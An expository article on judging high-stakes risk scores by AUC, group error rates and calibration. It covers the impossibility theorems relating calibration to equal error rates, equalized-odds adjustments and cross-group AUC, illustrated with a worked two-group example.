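# Judging high-stakes classifiers by AUC, group error rates and calibration together

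## Risk scores, thresholds and the measures computed from them

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a person. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of some outcome, such as a cancer, a heart attack within ten years, an unpaid loan or an arrest before trial. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare agencies use these scores to help decide whom to operate on, lend to, detain or investigate, and a wrong decision can damage somebody's health or take away their liberty.

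Tests of a risk score usually start with its AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. Fairness studies instead split the population into groups, such as by race or sex. They compare how often the tool wrongly flags people in each group and how often it misses people who have the outcome, and they check whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. All of these measures come from the same scores and outcomes, yet a tool can be equal between groups on some of them and very unequal on others.

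### From a score to a decision

A threshold turns a score into a decision. The tool flags everyone who scores at or above it, and the flag leads to some action. Thresholds in current use can be quite low. According to the American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025), the US guideline recommends drugs for stage 1 hypertension (a reading of 130–139 over 80–89) once a patient's estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 7.5%. Khan and Eaton report in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that the 2026 cholesterol guideline recommends drug treatment when the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is 5% or more, and calls it reasonable from 3%.

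Treating somebody who has a 95% chance of staying well can make sense because a miss can be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that a false alarm causes a loss of c and a miss causes a loss of 1 − c, on a scale where the two add up to 1. Flagging a person whose true risk is r then has an expected loss of (1 − r)c, and leaving that person alone has an expected loss of r(1 − c). Flagging has the lower expected loss when r exceeds c. So if the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is c, the relative loss from a false alarm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of how to test classifiers on this result.

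*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before an operation, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. Equivalently, it values the benefit of a necessary advanced operation at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. The threshold depends on this judgement about harm, so it can't be derived from tumour data alone. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

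This reasoning assumes that each person's case can be decided separately. But an intensive care unit with a fixed number of beds has to admit the highest scorers until the beds run out, so its threshold is the score of the last patient admitted. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that one threshold for all groups gives the best total result only if the score is close to the true probability and an error does the same harm no matter who suffers it. The second condition often fails. Refusing someone a loan for education probably does more harm than refusing someone else a loan of the same size for a holiday home.

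### Error rates at one threshold

With the threshold in place, every person falls into one of four cells of a confusion table. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom turned out to have a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the counts were these:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (estimated risk 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
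| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, here 164 of 460, or 35.7%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool does not flag, here 20 of 434, or 4.6%. The true positive rate (TPR), which doctors call sensitivity, is one minus the FNR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 414 of 578, or 71.6%.

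Another measure is accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, which is 79% for ADNEX. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences that were not about health, while AUC was the most common at the health conference. Accuracy is a poor fit for high-stakes decisions because it weights both kinds of error equally, so a missed ovarian cancer counts the same as a needless operation.

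FPR and FNR group people by their actual outcome, which nobody knows at the moment of decision, while PPV groups them by the tool's prediction. Mitchell and colleagues connect this difference to whose perspective one takes. A defendant who would not go on to commit a crime has an interest in the FPR, the chance that the tool flags someone like them anyway. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know the PPV. One common standard of fairness between groups requires equal PPV, and another, called equalized odds, requires equal true and false positive rates.

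Each of these rates is calculated at a single threshold. If the threshold drops from 10% to 5%, the tool still flags every woman it flagged before and may flag others, so the FNR can only fall or stay the same and the FPR can only rise or stay the same. An auditor's finding that two groups have equal error rates applies only to the threshold the auditor used, so a hospital or court that uses a different one has to recalculate the rates.

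### AUC, and what it leaves out

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids relying on a single threshold by plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. When the threshold is above every score, the tool flags nobody and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, flagging people with the outcome moves the curve up and flagging people without it moves the curve to the right, until the tool flags everyone and both rates are 1. AUC is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 for a score unrelated to the outcome and 1 for a perfect ranking.

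The area under the curve is also the chance that a random person with the outcome scores above a random person without it, with ties counting half. Each thin vertical slice under the curve has a width equal to a small share of the people without the outcome, and a height equal to the share of people with the outcome who score higher than those people. Adding up the slices gives the share of all pairs, each with one person who has the outcome and one who doesn't, in which the person with the outcome scores higher. Where people with and without the outcome have the same score, the curve runs diagonally, and the triangle under that diagonal adds half the share of tied pairs.

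Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists with a small set of CT images. One reader had rated 109 patients, 58 healthy and 51 with disease, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each healthy patient with each diseased one gives 2,958 pairs. They scored one point for each pair the reader ranked correctly and half a point for each tie. The total was 2,642 points, or 0.893 of the maximum, which matched the area measured from the plotted curve. The standard error was 0.032, so a sample of about a hundred patients determines the AUC only to within about 0.06 either way, which makes comparisons between small groups imprecise.

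Statisticians call what AUC measures "discrimination". Since that word has another meaning in any discussion of fairness, ranking accuracy is a safer name.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them does not change it. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. Less extreme versions of this happen. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a British study of 2 million patients that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so somebody choosing by AUC would have picked Framingham. But Framingham's risk estimates were too high. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with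 110 for QRISK2.

A threshold has to change when the scale of the scores changes. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline adopted new risk equations, PREVENT, whose estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the equations they replaced. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a 3% threshold on the new scale leads to statin discussions with about as many American adults as a 5% threshold did on the old one.

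AUC also doesn't measure how often a flag is right, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome (prevalence, in medicine). *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools for predicting rare violence, estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a PPV of around 70% when half the population has the outcome, 25% when a tenth does, and 10% when the base rate is 3%. If the two error rates in the ADNEX table stayed the same but only 3% of the women had cancer, the model would correctly flag about 29 out of 1,000 women and wrongly flag about 346, so fewer than 8 flags in 100 would be right.

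A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that using the tool does any good. Doctors often measure that by net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the odds at the threshold, all divided by the number of people assessed. At a 10% threshold the odds are 1 to 9, and ADNEX scores (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. Giving every woman the advanced operation would score 0.43. The model does better at this threshold, but by much less than an AUC of 0.91 might suggest. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) shows that when net benefit is totalled over a range of thresholds, the highest total a model can reach rises with its AUC, while the lowest does not depend on AUC. A model that ranks people well can therefore still have a low net benefit if its risk scores are badly scaled.

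AUC is still a reasonable measure. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues reject the common criticism that it misleads when the outcome is rare. They say it clearly measures one thing, how well a model ranks people by risk, and add that no AUC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful. Flores and colleagues adopt a subtler criticism from the statistician David Hand. AUC can also be read as an average of performance over many thresholds, and for a calibrated score the weights in that average depend on the model's own distribution of scores. The weight given to a missed cancer relative to a false alarm therefore varies between models for reasons unrelated to patients.

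### Calibration within groups

Calibration concerns the scale of the scores, which AUC ignores. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a fraction s of the people given score s have the outcome. Among people who score 0.3, for example, 30% of the women and 30% of the men have it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend this requirement by considering what happens without it. If a score of 0.3 went with a 20% risk for women and a 40% risk for men, anyone using the tool would have good reason to treat a woman and a man with the same score differently. These two errors could cancel out in the population as a whole, so calibration has to be checked separately in each group.

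Risk scores are often calibrated within groups even when developers don't aim for it. Mitchell and colleagues note that a flexible model with enough representative, well-measured data will tend towards the true probability in every group, even without data on group membership, because the other variables can stand in for it. But calibration often fails in new places and for particular groups. ADNEX ranks patients accurately, but it underestimated risk in the 894 women, 23% more of whom had cancer than its probabilities implied.

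A score can rank patients more accurately in one group but be better calibrated in another. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined APACHE IV, a score for the risk of dying in hospital, using the public part of a large set of intensive-care records. Its AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The researchers say the sample is too small to generalise from, since only about a tenth of the patients were African American and only about a tenth of all patients died. The example still shows that this pattern can occur and that comparing AUCs would have missed the miscalibration.

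Calibration does not require a score to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people within a group. If every member of a group is given that group's base rate, the score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC within the group is 0.5 and it is no help in choosing between members. A decision may also need less than full calibration. With a single threshold of 10%, it is enough that people scored above the threshold have actual risks over 10% and people scored below it have actual risks under 10%. Scoring someone 0.6 instead of 0.8 would not change that decision.

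### A calibrated score in two groups

An invented example shows how the measures behave on the same people. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and each person receives a score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

| Score | A: people | A: with outcome | A: without | B: people | B: with outcome | B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
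| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 410 | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |

In both A and B, exactly 20% of the people with a score of 0.2 have the outcome, as do 50% of those with 0.5 and 80% of those with 0.8, so the score is calibrated within groups. The two groups are distributed differently across these three scores, so the base rate is 59% in A and 41% in B.

For the within-group AUC, pair each of the 590 people in A who have the outcome with each of the 410 who do not. That makes 241,900 pairs. The 400 people with the outcome at 0.8 outrank the 310 people without it at the two lower values, which gives 124,000 pairs in the right order. The 150 at 0.5 outrank the 160 at 0.2 and add 24,000. Ties number 400 × 100, 150 × 150 and 40 × 160, or 68,900 in all, and count for 34,450. The total is 182,450, and dividing by 241,900 gives 0.754. Group B is group A turned upside down,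 with the low scores in place of the high ones and the people without the outcome in place of those with it, so its AUC is 0.754 as well. (Pairs that take one person from each group need a separate calculation.)

Now flag everyone at 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 59% | 41% |
| Within-group AUC | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| PPV | 80% (400 of 500) | 80% (160 of 200) |
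| FPR | 24.4% (100 of 410) | 6.8% (40 of 590) |
| FNR | 32.2% (190 of 590) | 61.0% (250 of 410) |

The score ranks people equally well in both groups, a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both, and flags are correct equally often in both. But people without the outcome are 3.6 times as likely to be flagged in A as in B, and people with the outcome are nearly twice as likely to be missed in B as in A. Which gap is harmful depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are detained, the 100 people in A who were flagged but did not have the outcome have grounds for complaint, whereas if they are treated, the 250 people in B who had the outcome but were not flagged do.

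Moving the threshold does not remove the gaps. Flagging everyone at 0.5 or above gives an FPR of 61.0% in A and 32.2% in B, and an FNR of 6.8% in A and 24.4% in B. The PPVs, which were equal at the 0.8 threshold, now differ too. In A, 550 of 800 flags are right (68.8%), and in B, 310 of 500 are (62.0%). This contradicts a remark by Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, that a score which means the same in every group must have equal PPV after thresholding. For a calibrated score, the PPV is the average score of the flagged people. At a threshold of 0.8, every flagged person has the same score, so the averages are equal. At 0.5, the flagged people in A are mostly at 0.8 and those in B mostly at 0.5. An auditor therefore has to check equal PPV separately from calibration.

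Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, proved in 2016 that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so the conflict in the example can arise even with a careful developer and good data. In the example's table, the AUCs and PPVs match across the groups but the error rates differ, and the law so far gives little guidance on which rows to use. The EU's AI Act requires the documents that accompany a high-risk system to cover its performance for specific groups of people. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the Act for leaving developers without the detail they would need to comply. One developer might report 0.754 for both groups and another might report false positive rates of 24.4% and 6.8%, and both would be describing the same tool accurately. Which of these figures should an evaluator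 report, and what can we conclude from them about whether the tool is good enough and fair enough to use?

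## Proofs that calibration and equal error rates conflict

In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, made different errors about Black and white defendants. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated. Two proofs from the same year show how both sides could be right. Both proofs apply to any score, whether a computer or a judge produces it.

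### Calibration fixes the average score

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group. The second is that people who have the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. These averages take the place of error rates, because if every score were 0 or 1, the average among people without the outcome would be the FPR and the average among people with it would be the TPR.

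To prove it, take a group with base rate p. Write x for the average score of its members who have the outcome and y for the average score of those who don't. Among people who score 0.2, a fifth have the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. The same holds at every other score, so the average score of the whole group must equal its base rate:

px + (1 − p)y = p

Rearranging gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). This is a straight line through x = 1, y = 0, and the base rate determines its slope. If two groups have the same x and the same y, that point must lie on both groups' lines. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at x = 1, y = 0, where everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the lines are identical, and giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three conditions.

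That last score is useless, and equal base rates don't guarantee that a better one exists. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding out whether a better score exists is computationally hard (NP-complete) when people with identical data must receive identical scores.

In the running example, x is 0.683 in group A and 0.544 in group B, while y is 0.456 in A and 0.317 in B. Both groups are on their lines, because 0.59 × 0.683 + 0.41 × 0.456 = 0.59 and 0.41 × 0.544 + 0.59 × 0.317 = 0.41. If a developer rebuilt the score so that x was equal in both groups, y would be 2.07 times as high in A as in B, because the odds p/(1 − p) are 1.44 in A and 0.69 in B. Better prediction would lower both values of y, but their ratio would stay at 2.07 until prediction was perfect.

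*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) also shows that training for accuracy alone often produces a calibrated score. A team that trains this way should therefore expect unequal error rates wherever base rates differ between groups.

Exact equality is a strict requirement, so Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If each condition holds to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). f is 0.105 at a tolerance of 1% and 0.318 at 5%. The second value is larger than the 18-point gap in base rates between A and B, so at a 5% tolerance the approximate theorem rules out nothing in the example.

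This bound is loose, though. If calibration holds exactly and only the averages may differ by up to 5%, the equations for the two lines still require x to be at least 0.95 in A and 0.91 in B. The example's score is far from meeting either requirement.

### One threshold and three rates

Chouldechova works with decisions at a single threshold instead of average scores. Take N people with base rate p. The tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the FPR:

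FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

At the 0.8 threshold, PPV is 80% in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. The false positive rate is 1.439 × 0.25 × 0.678 = 24.4% in group A and 0.695 × 0.25 × 0.390 = 6.8% in group B. Group A's rate is 3.6 times group B's. A factor of 2.07 comes from the difference in base rates, and the rest comes from the tool flagging a larger share of the people with the outcome in group A.

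If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the identity gives them different FPRs unless PPV is 100%. In that case there are no false positives, so both FPRs are zero whatever the base rates. The theorem about average scores has no such exception. A test that produces no false positives and misses 30% of cases in each group would have equal PPV, FNR and FPR across the groups, although it is far from perfect. Equal PPV covers only the people flagged, and among those not flagged the outcome would still be more common in the group with the higher base rate.

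Chouldechova's 2017 revision corrects the earlier remark that calibration guarantees equal PPV. It also shows that when a flag brings a fixed penalty, the gap between groups in average penalty among people without the outcome equals the penalty times the gap in FPR. If a flag meant 30 extra days in custody, people in A without the outcome would serve 5.3 days more on average than those in B.

### Why equal AUCs leave the conflict in place

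AUC appears in neither proof. Kleinberg and colleagues use only average scores and base rates, and Chouldechova uses only counts at one threshold. AUC reflects only the order of scores inside a group, which doesn't determine how many of the group's members lie above a given threshold. The only AUC that removes the conflict is 1. If a calibrated score ranks everyone with the outcome above everyone without it, people with different outcomes never share a score, so every score is 0 or 1 and prediction is perfect. At lower values, the conflict remains even if the two groups have equal AUCs, whether 0.754 or 0.95.

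*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) distinguishes matching ROC curves from identical ones. Two groups' curves match if they trace the same line, and are identical if each threshold also falls at the same point on that line in both groups. Groups with matching curves have equal AUCs, but they have equal error rates at every shared threshold only if the curves are identical.

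They construct a score that makes the best possible use of the data, including group membership. The two groups' ROC curves match, and people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in either group. But one group's scores are shifted relative to the other's, so any shared threshold produces unequal error rates. In the running example, the curves have the same area beneath them but are mirror images rather than identical.

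### Equal error rates from different thresholds

Hardt and colleagues also show how to equalize error rates without retraining the model. Their method gives each group its own threshold and, where that isn't enough, randomizes some decisions.

Flagging everyone who scores 0.8 gives group A an FPR of 24.4% and a TPR of 67.8%. Flagging everyone who scores 0.5 or above gives it an FPR of 61.0% and a TPR of 93.2%. If a lottery decides which of the two thresholds applies to each person, the group's rates fall on the straight line between those points. With lotteries, a group can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and its ROC curve, with straight lines filling in any dents in the curve. Equalized odds needs a point that both groups can reach, so the point must lie on or below both curves. The best point is on the upper edge of that shared region, and its position depends on the relative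 harm of false positives and false negatives.

In the example, the two curves cross at a point on that edge where the FPR is 0.29 and the TPR is 0.71. To reach it, the tool flags everyone at 0.8 in both groups, plus 12.6% of the people at 0.5 in A and 87.4% of the people at 0.5 in B. Error rates are then equal, but PPV is 77.9% in A and 63.0% in B, as the identity requires. Because the scores are calibrated, people who score 0.5 have the same actual risk in both groups, yet those in B are far more likely to be flagged.

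How much equalizing error rates increases the total loss depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If every error counts equally, a single threshold of 0.8 and the lottery do equally well here. Both make 580 errors among the 2,000 people, because a person at 0.5 is as likely to have the outcome as not. But if a false alarm counts 7 and a miss counts 3, the lowest total loss possible with equal error rates is 18% higher than the loss from the single threshold.

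Because the rule has to stay under both curves, it can't do better than the less predictable group allows. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, this adjustment can always bring a better-than-chance classifier to equalized odds without making it trivial. It adds that the adjusted classifier often performs worse than the original did in its weakest group.

Hardt and colleagues measured the loss on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with people divided into four racial groups. They imagined a lender who profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. Using one threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equalized odds kept 80.2%. A weaker rule, which equalized the chance of a loan across groups only for people who would not default, kept 92.8% and needed no lottery. They consider it an advantage of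 these rules that the lender bears the cost, because the lender can invest in better prediction and a badly predicted group can't.

### Keeping calibration and relaxing the error rates

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep calibration and require groups to match on only one measure of error. They calculate error from average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. The measure can be the error among people without the outcome, the error among people with it, or a weighted sum of the two. Requiring groups to match on two different measures brings back the impossibility.

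Their method makes the score worse for the group with the lower error. For a random fraction of that group, the tool withholds the real score and reports the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated, and its error rises with the fraction until everybody in the group has the same score. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, assuming nobody can improve the score for the other group. They dislike this solution because it ignores the data of people chosen at random. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) avoids the random selection by setting how much information the tool collects about each group.

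Sometimes even this much equality is impossible, as in the running example. People without the outcome have an average score of 0.456 in A and 0.317 in B, so the method has to raise B's average. Giving everybody in B the base rate raises it as far as possible, but only to 0.41. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle when they tried to equalize this average on COMPAS. On a dataset for predicting income, they could equalize the average scores of men and women with high incomes, but the gap between men and women with lower incomes grew.

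Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that calibration and equal error rates are compatible in more cases when the score has to be calibrated and the decision has to have equal error rates. The impossibility theorem applies to a single output that must satisfy both requirements. A score and the yes-or-no decision made from it are two outputs, and equal error rates at one threshold don't require equal average scores.

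They prove that a given set of decisions can come from some calibrated score and a shared threshold c if and only if, in each group, at least a fraction c of the people flagged have the outcome and less than a fraction c of the people not flagged have it. To prove sufficiency, they construct such a score by assigning everyone flagged their group's PPV and everyone else the outcome rate among the unflagged members of their group.

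The equalized-odds rule from the example passes this test. In A, 77.9% of the people flagged have the outcome, and 37.0% of those not flagged do. In B, the figures are 63.0% and 22.1%. Using these rates as scores gives people in A a score of 0.779 or 0.370, and people in B a score of 0.630 or 0.221. The new score is calibrated within groups, and a single threshold of 0.5 produces an FPR and an FNR of 29% in both groups.

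This does reconcile calibration with equal error rates, but the result depends on the threshold. A user who preferred a threshold of 0.7 would flag people in A and nobody in B. The score also still contains a lottery, which decides which of the people who used to score 0.5 get the higher value. Ranking accuracy falls too, from an AUC of 0.754 in each group to 0.71. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar limit this kind of loss by searching for the calibrated score closest to the original that produces the desired error rates. If the threshold is uncertain, they can keep an interval around it free of scores, which reduces accuracy further.

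Their tests suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. They equalized error rates on COMPAS scores at a threshold of 0.54 while preserving calibration. They also used a US household survey to simulate a lender who requires about a 90% chance that an applicant can pay their bills. With the most accurate score, 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education got loans, compared with 66.1% of creditworthy applicants without it. The adjusted score brought both figures to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive information out of the model, a common alternative, lowered the figures to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss to 0.591, which was worse for both groups and the lender.

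### Allowing small gaps

A hospital or bank might accept error rates that are nearly equal across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) ask how many combinations of rates are possible if each measure can differ between groups by a few percentage points.

Their formula covers FPR, FNR and accuracy. If the groups' base rates differ by g and each measure may differ by up to γ, the share of all FPR and FNR pairs that are possible is 4γ/g − 4γ²/g². For a gap of 18 points and a tolerance of 5, that is 80%. Accuracy is not part of the conflict that the theorems prove, so this large share does not offer a way around them. The equalized-odds rule in the example has an FPR and an FNR of 29% in both groups, so its accuracy is 71% in both, even with no tolerance.

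Bell and colleagues had no formula for PPV, so they divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and had a computer count the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

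They then used real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and travel. For 32 pairings of a prediction task with a way of dividing people into groups, they looked for a set of people to flag that met the tolerances on FPR, FNR and PPV. Only 3 pairings had no such set at any size. One was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rate was 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban students. However, the search used the actual outcomes, which are unknown when the decision is made. It shows that an acceptable set exists for the other 29 pairings, but not whether any model could find one from the data available beforehand.

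The running example shows what a tolerance can buy when the scores are all the tool has. Suppose it flags 300 of the 500 people at 0.8 in group A, chosen by lot. In group B it flags all 200 people at 0.8 and, again by lot, 40 of the 300 at 0.5. On average, every gap is then 5 points or less:

| | FPR (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.8 | 24.4% / 6.8% | 32.2% / 61.0% | 80% / 80% | 140 | 440 |
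| Equalized odds | 29.0% / 29.0% | 29.0% / 29.0% | 77.9% / 63.0% | 290 | 290 |
| All gaps within 5 points | 14.6% / 10.2% | 59.3% / 56.1% | 80% / 75% | 120 | 580 |

The 5-point tolerance makes the three measures compatible, but the tool now misses more than half of the people with the outcome in each group. No rule based on these scores can keep all three gaps within 5 points and catch at least half of those people in either group.

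Bell and colleagues find that flagging fewer people makes fair solutions easier to find, which they attribute to the higher PPV among the top scorers. A less encouraging reason is that when a tool flags almost nobody, every FPR is near 0 and every FNR is near 100%, so the gaps between groups in percentage points are small whatever the tool does. An FPR of 4% in one group and 0.5% in another would pass a 5-point tolerance, although innocent people in the first group would be eight times as likely to be flagged. A tolerance therefore also needs a limit on the ratio, at least where flags are rare.

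### Extensions from 2026

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict from particular pairs of measures to every finite checklist. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share of people flagged. The paper represents the whole difference between the groups' data as one vector and each criterion as a direction. A model satisfies a criterion when the vector has no component in that direction. A finite list covers only finitely many directions, so if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every check on the list and still fail one that is not on it. This holds even when base rates are equal.

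The theorem is a good reason not to certify a model as fair just because it passed a fixed set of tests. But under the theorem, any difference in the data can be a violation, even in features that no decision depends on, so nobody may have reason to care about the criterion that fails. Adding well-chosen tests also shrinks the worst remaining violation.

The same paper rederives the older results and adds a third requirement, that scores have the same distribution in both groups. When base rates differ, a calibrated score can't meet this requirement, because its average in each group must equal that group's base rate, 0.59 in A and 0.41 in B. A score that meets the requirement and also has equal error rates at every threshold carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines the corresponding conflict for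 yes-or-no decisions.

All of these proofs take the base rates as given, but in some settings people respond to the rule that judges them. For instance, they may decide whether to commit a crime based on how likely they are to be caught. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies this, building on a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues. In their model, the rule that minimizes total crime also gives both groups equal error rates, even though no one requires it to. The result requires the evidence about each person to be distributed the same way in both groups, and it does not make PPV equal.

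## How a pooled AUC divides between groups

Both groups in the running example have an AUC of 0.754, but the AUC for all 2,000 people is 0.773, so the pooled figure can't be an average of the two. The difference comes from pairs with one person from A and one from B, which neither group's AUC covers.

### Four kinds of pair

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split the pooled AUC by group. Pick one random person with the outcome and, independently, one random person without it. The first comes from A with probability w_A, which is A's share of everybody with the outcome. The second comes from A with probability v_A, which is A's share of everybody without it. Since the picks are independent, both come from A with probability w_A × v_A, and the other three combinations work the same way. Multiply the probability of each combination by the chance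 that the score ranks such a pair correctly, and the four products add up to the pooled AUC:

AUC = w_A v_A AUC(A) + w_B v_B AUC(B) + w_A v_B xAUC(A, B) + w_B v_A xAUC(B, A)

AUC(A) and AUC(B) are the within-group AUCs. xAUC(A, B) is a cross-group AUC, the chance that a random person from A with the outcome scores above a random person from B without it. In xAUC(B, A), the person with the outcome comes from B and the person without it comes from A. As before, ties count as half.

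Group A has 590 of the 1,000 people with the outcome and 410 of the 1,000 without it, so w_A is 0.59 and v_A is 0.41.

| Person with the outcome | Person without it | Pairs | Share of all pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 241,900 | 24.2% | 0.754 |
| B | B | 241,900 | 24.2% | 0.754 |
| A | B | 348,100 | 34.8% | 0.883 |
| B | A | 168,100 | 16.8% | 0.600 |
| Either | Either | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.773 |

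More than half of the pairs cross the groups, and the score ranks these pairs much more accurately when the person with the outcome is from A than when that person is from B. There are also 2.07 times as many pairs of the first kind, which is the ratio of A's base-rate odds to B's. The cross-group pairs therefore have a combined AUC of 0.791, which pulls the pooled AUC above 0.754. Part of the pooled AUC here comes from the score reflecting that people in A have the outcome more often.

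### What the low figure means for people

When each of the 410 people in B with the outcome is paired with each of the 410 in A without it, the score puts 43.8% of pairs in the right order, ties 32.4% and puts 23.8% in the wrong order. When the person with the outcome comes from A and the other from B, only 3.9% of pairs are in the wrong order.

When the tool ranks a pair in the wrong order, it may treat both people badly. Suppose a clinic has one place left on a treatment programme and two candidates, a patient from B who will fall ill and a patient from A who won't. In nearly a quarter of such cases, the place goes to the patient from A. If a court uses the score to decide whom to detain, the same mistake leads it to jail the person from A and release the person from B. With any threshold between their two scores, the person from A is a false positive and the person from B is a false negative.

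Kallus and Zhou define a cross-ROC curve, which plots one group's true positive rate (TPR) against the other group's false positive rate (FPR) as a shared threshold moves. xAUC is the area under this curve. At the 0.8 threshold in the example, one cross-ROC curve pairs a TPR of 67.8% in A with an FPR of 6.8% in B, and the other pairs a TPR of 39.0% in B with an FPR of 24.4% in A. If equalized odds held at every threshold, both cross-ROC curves would coincide with the groups' own ROC curves, and all four AUCs in the decomposition would be equal.

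An average of 0.600 can also hide large differences between individuals. Kallus and Zhou suggest calculating, for each person without the outcome, the share of people with the outcome in the other group who rank above them. Among people in A without the outcome, that share is 0.878 for those who score 0.2, 0.573 for those who score 0.5 and 0.195 for the 100 who score 0.8. Those 100 bear most of the harm when a high score is bad for the person who gets it, and a developer improving the tool should probably look at their data first.

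Within-group AUCs don't measure how members of one group rank against members of the other. Adding 1 to the score of everyone in B leaves the order inside each group unchanged, so both within-group AUCs remain 0.754. But everyone in B now outranks everyone in A, so xAUC(B, A) rises to 1, xAUC(A, B) falls to 0 and the pooled AUC drops to 0.533. Kallus and Zhou found a milder version of this in COMPAS data, where the cross-group AUCs differed by 0.21 although the within-group AUCs differed by less than 0.04.

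They also work out when such a gap arises if scores follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions. If all the distributions have the same spread, the gap depends only on average scores. Each group has one average for people with the outcome and another for people without it. The group whose two averages have the larger sum has the higher xAUC when it supplies the person with the outcome. In the running example, the sums are 1.139 for A and 0.861 for B. The distributions there aren't normal, but the gap has the predicted direction. A gap can also arise when the sums are equal, if the spread of scores differs between the groups.

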